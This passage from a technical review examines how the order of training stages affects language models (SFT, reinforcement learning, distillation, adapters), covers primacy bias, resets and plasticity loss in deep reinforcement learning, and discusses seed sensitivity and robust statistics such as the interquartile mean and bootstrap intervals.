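| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |
| The same, with a penalty on changes to the output probabilities | 38.3 |

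The two orders differ by 15 points. Overwriting cannot fully explain the gap. If SFT had only erased the effects of the earlier reinforcement learning, the model should have scored near 47.3, the score for SFT alone. It scored ten points below that, and did worse than the original model on two of the five benchmarks.

Fu and colleagues explain the gap with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning left the model with very low entropy, so it was nearly certain of each token. SFT then raised the entropy sharply while the score fell, and the entropy declined slowly before levelling off after about 90 steps. When SFT came first, the entropy rose only briefly and then kept falling as the score improved. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had reduced the model's ability to learn from further training.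 But entropy and performance changed together, so the entropy may be a symptom of the gap rather than its cause.

They tuned the hyperparameters for each method, so the table compares the two orders at their tuned settings. This is fair for choosing a recipe but does not isolate the effect of order at a shared learning rate.

### Where to put distillation

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, combined three kinds of stage. Their main student was Qwen3-4B-Base and their teacher was Qwen3-14B. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark:

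| Stages | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 29.2% |
| RLVR, then distillation | 28.4% |
| SFT, then distillation | 35.3% |
| SFT, then RLVR | 33.4–36.8% |
| Distillation, then RLVR | 38.5–43.1% |

After RLVR, the student scored 38.5%, only 3.6 points below the teacher. Distillation then lowered its score by ten points, even though its output probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The distillation objective did not reward correct answers, so the student could match the teacher better and still solve fewer problems. Overwriting fits this result well, since the student ended close to where distillation alone would have left it.

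The reverse order ended at least ten points higher. But in both orders, the first stage used mathematics problems from OpenThoughts and the second used problems from DAPO, so each method trained on different data depending on its position. Each method had the same learning rate and number of sampled responses per prompt in both positions, but the number of steps was not matched.

The comparison between SFT and RLVR as preparation for distillation is less controlled. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher and one stored solution per prompt, while RLVR sampled eight responses. The distillation stage that followed used the same settings in both cases, but it allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the study's basic distillation runs, so small differences from the first row of the table mean little.

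Extending SFT beyond 75 steps barely raised the peak accuracy during distillation. The peak was 30.9% with 25 steps of SFT, 35.1% with 75 steps, and between 35.1% and 35.4% with 150 to 348 steps.

Reinforcement learning did help distillation when Acikgoz and colleagues applied it to the teacher. RLVR raised the teacher's accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and a student distilled from it reached 42.2%. Adding a short SFT stage for the student raised this to 43.8%. Distillation took the same number of steps as for the student that reached 29.2%, but the preparation used extra computation.

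The cleanest test compares SFT and distillation as preparation for RLVR. Both used the same learning rate, 64 prompts per batch, and the same prompts in the same order, except for a small validation set withheld from SFT. The RLVR stage that followed was also identical. The SFT students began RLVR with slightly higher accuracy on average, but every distilled student finished with higher accuracy. The amount of training text differed, because distillation used four responses per prompt and SFT used one.

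The result also weakens the case for entropy as a general explanation. The SFT and distilled students had overlapping entropy at the start of RLVR, and some SFT students finished lower than distilled ones despite starting with higher entropy. Fu and colleagues studied a different transition, from reinforcement learning to SFT, so their account may still hold there. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because it trains the student on the kind of responses it will produce during RLVR.

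Two smaller students also scored higher after RLVR when it followed distillation rather than SFT, but they had scored higher before RLVR too. The ranges in the table come from switching to RLVR at different checkpoints, not from different seeds. The student that switched after 50 distillation steps reached 43.1%, while those that switched later reached only 38.5–40.8%.

### An agent trained through four stages

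Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, followed a model's skills through a longer sequence. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following precise instructions. The score for each stage's own task is in bold:

| After training on | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
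|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | **25.8** | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | **45.2** | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | **34.0** | 41.3 |
| Instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | **84.8** |

The shop stage removed almost all the gains in mathematics and search. Earlier stages had much less effect on learning a new skill. Training the base model on search, shop or instructions alone gave scores of 49.9, 33.2 and 86.2, all within five points of the bold figures.

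The search score rose from 14.6 to 33.5 in the last stage, even though that stage contained no search training. Much of this rise may be new learning rather than the return of an earlier skill, because instruction training alone raised the base model's search score from 13.3 to 26.4. The rise in mathematics from 6.0 to 10.2 is better evidence that an earlier skill survived, because instruction training alone lowered the base model's mathematics score to zero.

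Wang and colleagues also checked which kind of training changed the model's predictions. They took solutions written by the model after its mathematics stage and had each later version predict the same text. At positions where the first model had been confident, later versions almost always kept its top choice. On one set of contest problems, the less certain positions, about 5% of the total, changed as follows:

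| Later training | Share of uncertain positions with the same top choice |
|---|---|
| Search, SFT part | 73.8% |
| Search, reinforcement learning part | 73.8% |
| Shop, SFT part | 67.2% |
| Shop, reinforcement learning part | 67.2% |
| Instructions, reinforcement learning only | 66.8% |

Nearly all of the change came from SFT, which also moved the weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning typically did. But the number of changed predictions does not determine how much skill a model loses. Search training changed the most predictions and lowered the mathematics score by 2.5 points. With shop training, fewer predictions changed, but the score fell by 17 points.

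Each stage had its own data and training environment, and Wang and colleagues tested only one order. The experiment shows how much later stages can damage earlier skills, but not whether another order would have worked better.

### Two orders of related tasks

Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026), in *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, did swap tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on social media posts to identify a mental-health problem, the emotions in the post, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. Sentiment came last in both orders. The scores are micro-F1, which equals ordinary accuracy for the problem and sentiment tasks:

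| Stages completed | Problem | Emotion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | 0.293 | 0.565 |
| Problem | 0.739 | 0.466 | 0.864 |
| Problem, emotion | 0.755 | 0.470 | 0.864 |
| Problem, emotion, sentiment | 0.762 | 0.438 | 0.864 |
| Emotion | 0.626 | 0.600 | 0.946 |
| Emotion, problem | 0.682 | 0.598 | 0.939 |
| Emotion, problem, sentiment | 0.626 | 0.605 | 0.946 |

Both of the swapped tasks did better when they were trained first, the opposite of what we would expect if later training simply overwrote earlier training. Emotion training raised the emotion score by 0.31 when it came first and by only 0.003 when it came second, so the first stage seems to have limited what the model could learn in the second.

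The evidence is weak, however. Each task had the same data, learning rate and maximum number of epochs in both orders, but the models trained for up to ten epochs on problem detection and up to three on the other tasks. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be confounded with the effect of order. They also trained each sequence only once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test posts but not variation between runs. The sentiment scores are not very informative, because a model that labelled every post negative would score 0.939. Some scores also repeat exactly across stages. For example, the sentiment score was 0.8635 for three successive models, including the one trained on sentiment, which is unusual enough that the experiment should be repeated.

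### What happens with separate adapters

Bhat and colleagues froze the original model's weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights. Every stage updated the same adapter, so training on a later task could still overwrite what the adapter had learned from an earlier one.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, gave each subject area its own adapter. Their method uses similarities in vocabulary and meaning to group compatible areas into stages, which it trains one after another. Changing the order of the stages changed the results by at most 0.2 points.

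This result is expected if overwriting causes most order effects, since a later stage cannot damage weights it does not update. But separate adapters also give each stage fresh weights, so an earlier stage has less chance to limit a later one. The result therefore suggests that shared weights cause the problem, but it does not show which of the two effects matters more. The separation may also have been incomplete, because the method allows small changes to the shared model.

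Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with agents. They trained a shared model on a mixture of successful examples from four tasks (search, shopping, instructions and mathematics), froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate adapter for each task. The system chose the adapter that matched the current environment. It scored 49.7 on search, 32.9 on shopping and 85.0 on instructions, all within 1.2 points of the scores of models trained on only one task. It scored 21.0 on mathematics, compared with 25.8 for the model trained only on that task.

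The mixture had already brought search to 48.3 and mathematics to 22.3, so the adapters mainly helped the other two tasks. They raised the shop score from 22.3 to 32.9 and the instruction score from 53.6 to 85.0. Because every adapter starts from the same frozen model, the order in which developers train them makes no difference. However, the system has to select the right adapter, and Wang and colleagues did not test tasks that need several adapters at once.

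### Training on both objectives together

Another way to avoid choosing an order is to train on both objectives at once, which can reach a lower total loss than SFT followed by preference training. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, an SFT loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and a preference loss of $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. Running SFT to its minimum and then preference training to its minimum leaves $w$ at −1, where the two losses add up to 2. Minimizing their sum directly leaves $w$ at 0, where they add up to 1.

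Stopping preference training halfway would also leave the weight at 0. With more weights, no single stopping time is right for all of them. Suppose that the two minima are one unit apart along each of two weights, that the SFT loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions, and that the preference loss has curvatures of 1 and 3. With very small steps, the totals are:

| Training | Sum of the two losses |
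|---|---|
| Both objectives together | 0.625 |
| SFT, then preference training stopped at the best moment | 0.637 |
| SFT, then preference training to its minimum | 1 |

A well-timed second stage can bring the total loss close to the joint minimum. Much of the excess loss from sequential training in this example comes from running the last stage too long. The example leaves out the other reason why the order of stages matters, because its losses do not depend on what the model writes.

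Fu and colleagues combined SFT and reinforcement learning in a single stage. In a preliminary test, simply adding the two losses improved the model faster than running the stages in sequence. Their full method averaged 59.1 on the five benchmarks, compared with 52.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also uses entropy to adjust the weight of each objective and applies reinforcement learning to the example solutions, so the 6.6-point gain does not measure the effect of joint training alone.

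Joint training can also fail. When Bhat and colleagues trained a model to give all three labels in one response, its score for identifying the mental-health problem fell to 0.195 because it labelled almost every post as anxiety. This experiment tested one demanding output format. Mixing the three tasks as separate examples would be a fairer comparison with sequential training, since the model would still answer only one question at a time.

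### Order within a stage

The order of examples within a stage can also matter. A 2026 olympiad-reasoning model was trained on examples ordered by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. In validation runs, the model scored 39.5 with a random order, 55.8 with high-perplexity examples first and 24.3 with low-perplexity examples first.

The recency effect is one possible explanation. When high-perplexity examples come first, training ends on low-perplexity text, which may restore behavior that the earlier examples disrupted. The runs started from a post-trained model, which already had such behavior to lose. A base model might respond differently.

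### Whether safety training survives later stages

Any fine-tuning after safety training could weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so one precaution is to put safety training last. Wang and colleagues describe a full training sequence that ends this way, and they report that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 ended with a light stage of reinforcement learning for safety and style. Microsoft kept some science and coding problems in that stage to preserve the model's reasoning. This order protects safety training only until someone fine-tunes the model again.

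Wang and colleagues did not run a safety stage or measure refusals, but their instruction-following results allow an indirect comparison. After the four stages, they tried two ways of restoring the lost skills. SFT on successful examples from all four tasks, including instruction following, lowered the instruction-following score from 84.8 to 53.6. On-policy distillation, with the checkpoint from each stage as the teacher for that stage's task, kept the instruction-following score at 84.6 and raised the mathematics score from 10.2 to 21.3.

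The two methods differed in data and number of steps as well as training signal, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the result. It does show that including examples of a behaviour in a later stage may not be enough to preserve it. Refusals could be more or less durable than instruction following, so a developer would need to measure refusals again after each new stage.

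## Primacy bias in deep reinforcement learning

An early stage of fine-tuning can limit what a language model learns from a later one. Early experience can similarly limit later learning within a single run of reinforcement learning, where it shapes both the agent's weights and the data the agent later collects.

### How early data shapes later data

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that chooses the action. Its value function estimates the total future reward after a given action in a given state, counting each later reward a little less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) represents the policy and another (the critic) represents the value function. Training pulls the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

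$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The target contains the critic's own estimate, so it moves as the critic learns.

The replay ratio of an agent that trains on experience stored in a replay buffer is the number of weight updates it makes per step in the environment. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from limited experience, which matters when each step takes time on a real robot. DQN, an early agent for Atari games, made one update for every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that ratios of 4 or more are now common among the best agents.

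The policy also determines what enters the buffer. Suppose a simulated walking robot gets a little reward for lunging forward and falling over. If it trains heavily on its first falls, its policy produces more falls, which then fill the buffer.

Early experience also gets more use. If the buffer keeps everything and the code samples from it uniformly, the experience from step $i$ appears in about $Rb\ln(T/i)$ training examples by step $T$, where $R$ is the replay ratio and $b$ the batch size. For a million steps and batches of 256:

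| Experience collected at step | Times used, replay ratio 1 | Times used, replay ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 57,000 |
| 100,000 | 590 | 19,000 |
| 900,000 | 27 | 860 |

This imbalance alone does not give early data a lasting influence. The extra uses all come early in the run, and in the one-weight model their effect would fade as training continued. Early experience can do lasting harm only if it changes the network in a way that later updates don't undo.

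### Two tests of the bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested whether such harm occurs. They borrowed the term "primacy bias" from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learn first.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment that used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, the agent collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally with one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. Nobody would train a practical agent this way, so the experiment shows that early training can do lasting damage, but not that it normally does.

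A second test used a more realistic replay ratio of 9, at which the agent also performed poorly. To check whether bad data was the cause, Nikishin and colleagues gave the failing agent's buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible score, so the data were good enough to learn from and the problem was in the old agent's weights. The new agent also never trained on a nearly empty buffer, the suspected cause of the damage.

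In another task, the agent had to swing up a pole and got a reward only when it succeeded. One agent reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts but could not learn from those successes and made no progress.

### How resets work

The remedy gives the existing agent the same fresh start without discarding its experience:

1. The agent trains normally for a fixed number of steps.
2. The code replaces the weights of some or all layers with new random values. It also clears the optimizer's stored averages for those weights, though leaving them in place makes almost no difference.
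3. The replay buffer stays as it is.
4. The agent goes straight back to acting and training, and the cycle repeats.

Nikishin and colleagues applied resets to three agents. SPR played Atari games for 100,000 steps each, about two hours of play. SAC and DrQ controlled simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC from exact measurements such as joint positions and DrQ from images. An Atari score of 0 is random play and 1 is human level, while the robot scores go up to 1,000. All scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

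| Agent | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Each score is the best over several settings, so the comparison does not depend on choosing a replay ratio that favors resets. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two agents.

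The gains from resets varied by task. In the Atari game Demon Attack, resets more than doubled SPR's score, from 1,292 to 2,778, but in Battle Zone they lowered it from 10,874 to 8,821. SAC succeeded consistently without resets in cheetah-run, where a simulated two-legged animal learns to run. Resets brought no major benefit in that task and caused brief drops in performance. In hopper-hop and humanoid-run, the agent recovered after each reset and then exceeded its earlier score.

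How many layers to reset depends on which layers hold useful knowledge. Resetting SPR's whole network clearly hurt it, probably because its earlier layers had spent a long time learning to interpret the screen. SAC receives exact measurements, so it has less to relearn. Nikishin and colleagues recommend 3 to 10 resets per run, although one was enough in some tasks. Returning the layers to their original random values worked as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not just unlucky starting weights.

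Agents recover quickly after a reset mainly because they keep the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, the new weights train from the start on everything the agent has collected, including good attempts that weren't available when the first weights began training. A high replay ratio also helps, because the agent makes many updates per environment step. In cheetah-run, with a ratio of 32, recovery took a few thousand steps, and 3,000 steps at that ratio include 96,000 updates.

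### Replay ratio and the size of the gain

The benefit of resets depends strongly on the replay ratio. For SAC, the scores were:

| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At a ratio of one update per step, resets seem to have lowered the score, although the confidence intervals overlap. The agent has few updates in which to relearn what it lost in each reset. As the ratio rises, the agent without resets gets steadily worse, while the agent with resets scores best at ratios of 9 and 32. Resets therefore help in large part by making high ratios usable. An agent that trains at a low ratio may have little primacy bias to correct.

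D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues built on this in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023). They argue that each update reduces a network's ability to learn, so a high replay ratio exhausts that ability before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore scheduled resets by the number of updates. They reset their Atari agent every 40,000 updates, or every 20,000 steps at a ratio of 2 and every 2,500 at a ratio of 16. Each reset replaced the last layers completely but moved the early layers only 20% of the way towards random values, similar to the remedy for warm-started image classifiers.

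Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, used a much larger network and resets that moved the early layers' weights 50% of the way toward new random values. With a replay ratio of 8, their agent, BBF, achieved an interquartile mean score above human level after two hours of play per game. Removing the resets clearly lowered its score. Enlarging the older agent's network alone had made its performance collapse, so resets were only one of several changes BBF needed.

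The advantage of resets may shrink when data are plentiful. Schwarzer and colleagues trained SPR, which has no resets, and the older agent with resets for a million steps at a ratio of 2. By the end, the agent with resets had lost its lead over SPR. BBF, which also uses resets, stayed ahead of both.

### What a reset costs

Resets add no computation, but they temporarily make the agent worse. If the agent is reset every 200,000 steps and takes 3,000 steps to recover, it performs poorly for 1.5% of its training. This hardly matters in a simulator. On a real robot, an untrained policy could break the machine or injure someone in its first few steps, and an agent that runs a factory or manages patients' treatment would make its worst decisions just after each reset. These risks apply only while the agent is learning on the real system, since a finished agent needs no more resets.

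Nikishin and colleagues suggest, but do not test, two ways to reduce the drop. The agent could train the new weights on the buffer for a while before acting again, or it could mix its old and new policies for a time. Each would require pausing the task or keeping the old policy.

Resets also require a large store of past experience, which some systems cannot keep, and they help only if that experience contains something worth learning. If the first policy earns no reward, starting again from a similar policy does not help. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAC with resets did no better than random movement on a set of tasks with a simulated dog, which has many joints to control.

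### Overfitting or diverging value estimates?

Nikishin and colleagues explain the bias as overfitting, meaning that the network fits its early experience so closely that it does badly on anything else. Li, Kumar and colleagues support a version of this view in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023). They measured how far the critic's estimates were from their targets on experience held back from training, and found that methods that performed well kept this error low.

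Hussing and colleagues point out that an overfitted critic should at least be accurate on the data it trained on. They repeated the test of heavy early training on an easier task, in which a simulated finger spins a small object. The agent collected 1,000 random steps, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. The critic's estimates became enormous even for the actions in the buffer, even though the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ with rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

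The moving target makes such growth possible. Suppose the reward is always 1, and the critic rates some action that the agent has never tried 5% higher than the actions in the buffer. The policy prefers the untried action, so the target becomes $1 + 0.99 \times 1.05\,Q$. If each round of training fits the critic to the current target, the estimates grow as follows:

| Rounds of training | Correct value for the untried action | Value 5% too high |
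|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 1,190 |
| 200 | 87 | 58,600 |

The agent would discover the error if it took the untried action even once, but it collects no new data during these updates. A high replay ratio causes a milder form of the same problem because the agent makes more updates before new data can correct its errors.

Hussing and colleagues tested this mechanism by adding a penalty that kept the policy close to the actions in the buffer. The estimates still grew, but much less. The researchers suspect that Adam amplifies the remaining errors, because its running averages carry large updates forward.

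Their own remedy changes one line of code in the critic. It divides the output vector of the second-to-last layer by its length, so (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8), and only the final layer can set the size of the estimate. With this change, the agent began to learn as soon as the 100,000 early updates ended. Overfitting cannot easily explain why the agent failed without the change, since the changed agent had trained just as long on the same 1,000 steps.

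They also found that agents could recover from heavy early training without any remedy, though recovery often took a long time and some runs did not recover. The first test by Nikishin and colleagues had a different result, but it also used different tasks and amounts of early data. In humanoid-run with a replay ratio of 32, the estimates diverged at unpredictable points throughout training, so the failure isn't always tied to early experience. Nikishin and colleagues had also shown a run in which the estimates diverged and did not return to normal for hundreds of thousands of steps, until a reset fixed them.

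Diverging estimates explain only part of the problem. Across a set of control tasks, the normalized critic at a replay ratio of 8 did about as well as ordinary resets at 32. When Hussing and colleagues raised its ratio to 32, it did slightly worse, and adding resets of both the actor and the critic gave the best average scores. Resetting only the actor recovered much of the lost performance, so part of the remaining problem was in the policy.

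### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn from new data. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) linked loss of plasticity to neurons that have become almost inactive. In their main experiments, they called a neuron dormant if its average activity was at most 10% of the average for its layer. The number of completely inactive neurons rose steadily during training, and faster at higher replay ratios. Removing these neurons did not affect the agent's performance, so the network was using less and less of its capacity.

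To find the cause, they varied the data and the targets separately:

| Training | Inactive neurons over time |
|---|---|
| Image classifier, fixed labels | Fall |
| Image classifier, labels reshuffled during training | Rise, with a jump at each reshuffle |
| Agent, fixed data, moving targets | Rise |
| Agent, fixed data, fixed random targets | Fall |

The main cause was therefore the changing targets, not the changing data. This weakens the idea that the loop between policy and data causes the damage, at least for this measure.

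Sokar and colleagues tested loss of plasticity separately from diverging estimates. They took a network that had many dormant neurons after training at a replay ratio of 1 and trained it to copy the outputs of a better agent. Because those outputs were fixed, the critic's own estimates could no longer inflate its target. A new network kept improving on this task, while the old one got worse. Earlier divergence may have helped to damage the old network, but the damage persisted when the targets were fixed.

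Their remedy, ReDo, resets only the dormant neurons. It gives them new random incoming weights so they can learn again, and sets their outgoing weights to zero so the network's output changes very little. This avoids the collapse that follows an ordinary reset. On 17 Atari games with DQN at a replay ratio of 1, ReDo scored higher than both Nikishin and colleagues' resets and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

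Other signs of lost plasticity include growing weights and less variety in the network's internal features. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that research has shifted from early overfitting to measurable causes such as these. None of these causes explains the whole problem.

The success of resets does not show which explanation is right, because a reset removes every kind of damage at once. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) built 64 versions of SAC from remedies that each targeted overestimation, overfitting or loss of plasticity. They ran each version on 14 tasks, with ten seeds per task. Full resets, designed to restore plasticity, were the most reliable remedy at a replay ratio of 16. They also reduced overestimation and changed the measures of overfitting, often more than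 the methods designed for those problems did. Layer normalization, which keeps a layer's signals at a steady size, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so.

Overestimation had the strongest correlation with poor scores in most tasks, but in the dog tasks the size of the critic's gradients predicted the scores better. These are correlations across runs, so overestimation or large gradients could be a result of failure rather than a cause. The causes probably also worsen one another. In some of Hussing and colleagues' runs, the value estimates grew very large and then collapsed, as the features lost much of their variety. The experiments with fixed targets and normalized critics are stronger evidence than the correlations, and together they support at least two mechanisms, whose importance varies by task.

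### Alternatives to full resets

If the failure comes mainly from unstable values, a better network design can prevent it without resets. Hussing and colleagues' normalized critic made good progress on the dog tasks at a replay ratio of only 1. With a ratio of 8 and resets, it matched TD-MPC2, a strong agent that also learns a model of its environment. Nauman and colleagues also found that layer normalization was essential on these tasks and worked best together with resets. The normalization lets the first policy earn some reward, so the network has rewarded experience to learn from after a reset.

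*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, reports that enlarging a strongly regularized critic works better than raising the replay ratio alone. *AltNet* (2025) describes a method meant to restore plasticity without losing stability, and reports that it scores higher than SAC at any replay ratio, with fewer updates per step. In the paper's tests, SAC improved when the ratio rose from 1 to 8 but did much worse at 32. This comparison is with SAC alone, so it doesn't show that the method beats SAC with resets or normalization.

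### Does the bias appear in language models?

A language model trained with reinforcement learning also produces its own training data, so a poor early policy could limit what it learns later. But two of the likely causes of primacy bias are weaker in the group-based RLVR described earlier. It computes its scores directly from rewards and has no critic whose estimates could diverge. It also usually trains on newly sampled answers, rather than making thousands of updates on a small buffer of early ones.

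*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applies the term to a different kind of early experience, pretraining data. The researchers varied the class imbalance in an image classifier's pretraining data, then applied reinforcement learning with easy, hard or evenly mixed examples. Common classes dominated the features the network learned in pretraining. Under some conditions, reinforcement learning barely changed those features, and hard and rare examples remained underexplored. The researchers suggest that the same process limits which reasoning problems a language model can learn to solve. This fits the earlier point that RLVR gets little training signal from problems a model rarely solves.

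Early data may have similar effects in ordinary language-model training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), long early training on one kind of text made models with 100 million to a billion weights worse at fitting another kind later. The effect was stronger in small models. In larger ones, the sets of units used for the two kinds of text overlapped less. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-style models eventually lose plasticity too. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling the number of weights less than doubled the number of training tokens before it began.

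Neither of these studies used reinforcement learning, and the RLVR study concerns what a model brings from pretraining. It is therefore still an open question whether early experience within reinforcement learning damages a language model. To find out, researchers could adapt Nikishin and colleagues' buffer test by saving the answers of a model that has stopped improving and training a fresh copy of the starting model on them. If the copy overtook the stalled model, the data would have been good enough, so the cause of the stall would be in the stalled model's weights.

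## Seed sensitivity in reinforcement learning results

A random seed can affect a reinforcement learning agent more than a network trained on a fixed dataset. The seed changes how the agent explores, and therefore the data it learns from. Because that data changes the policy, which in turn determines what data the agent collects next, the difference can grow during training.

### Why data order cannot vary alone

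Suppose an agent can pull lever A, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, or lever B, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent tries each lever once and then always pulls the one with the higher average reward so far. If the first pull of A gives 0 and the first pull of B gives 1, the agent never tries A again, because B's average can never fall to 0. The agent therefore gets stuck on the worse lever with at least 20% of seeds. A learner given 1,000 recorded pulls of each lever would choose the worse lever for only about three datasets in a million, and shuffling the records would not change its choice.

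Practical agents keep taking some random actions, which helps them recover from early bad luck. But according to *Let's Play Again* (2019), agents with poorly chosen early actions may settle on a mediocre strategy and never earn a high reward.

With a fixed dataset, researchers can change only the order of the examples, as Jordan did with images. In reinforcement learning, they can change the seed that draws batches from the replay buffer and nothing else, but the first different batch changes the weights and therefore the agent's later actions, so the two runs then collect different experience. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes experiments on individual sources of randomness, but such experiments can only identify what started a divergence. Training on a stored buffer without new actions would isolate the effect of order,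 but the agent's actions would no longer affect its training data.

The same problem arises when a language model learns from its own answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a test with three seeds that used the same training questions in every run. The order of the questions, the adapter's starting weights and the sampling of answers all changed together, so the differences between runs cannot isolate the effect of order.

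### Two groups of five runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same agent ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the seed. They used TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves, the two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A statistical test comparing the two groups, averaged over all of training, gave $t=-9.09$ and $p=0.0016$.

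That p-value is too small to take literally. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even the most extreme split has a 0.8% chance of occurring at random. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can be misleading, but not how often they are. An earlier paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), reports similar results for TRPO and a second algorithm, DDPG. It also notes that several public codebases included a routine for finding the best seed.

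The uncertainty depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. For DDPG on the running task, Henderson and colleagues report an average score of 5,037, with a 95% interval from 3,664 to 6,574. For TRPO on a hopping-robot task, the average was 2,965, with an interval from 2,854 to 3,076. The number of runs needed therefore varies between comparisons, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies the kind of power calculation described earlier to this problem.

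### Re-examining published comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined whether published rankings would hold with new seeds. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game. Most papers had reported three or five runs on it. They trained each of five published agents 100 times on each of 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from these results and calculated the score that a paper with only those runs would have reported.

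Papers usually reported the median across games, and this median varied widely between sets of runs. An agent called OTR had a higher published score than one called DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over another agent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable median on this benchmark requires 50–100 runs.

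Some of the apparent progress came from the way researchers scored their agents. The published result for an agent called CURL used maximum scores, while other papers used scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another agent, DER, the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Published results on simulated robots had similar problems. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of giving a higher score on a randomly chosen game. This figure does not measure the size of a gain, so a small but real improvement could also give 60%.

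### The interquartile mean

The scores in the reset experiments were interquartile means (IQMs), which average the middle half of the results. Suppose that five runs on one task score 10, 60, 70, 74 and 86, where the 10 is a failed run. Five scores do not divide into quarters, so this example drops one score from each end and averages the other three. The table also shows what happens if the run that scored 60 fails as well:

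| Summary | One failed run | Two failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 50 |
| Median | 70 | 70 |
| IQM | 68 | 51 |

The single failure lowers the mean a lot but hardly affects the IQM. The second failure sharply lowers the IQM but doesn't change the median. In their tests, Agarwal and colleagues also found that detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

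On a benchmark with many tasks, the IQM pools all the scores before dropping any. Five runs on 26 games give 130 scores, and the lowest quarter may come mostly from hard games rather than failed runs. The IQM is also a poor summary when failures matter most, as with a robot that could injure someone. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the share of runs above each possible score. In the example with one failure, 80% of runs score above 50.

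### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change if the researchers repeated the experiment. For the five scores above, the method is:

1. Draw five scores at random from the list, with replacement, so that some can appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

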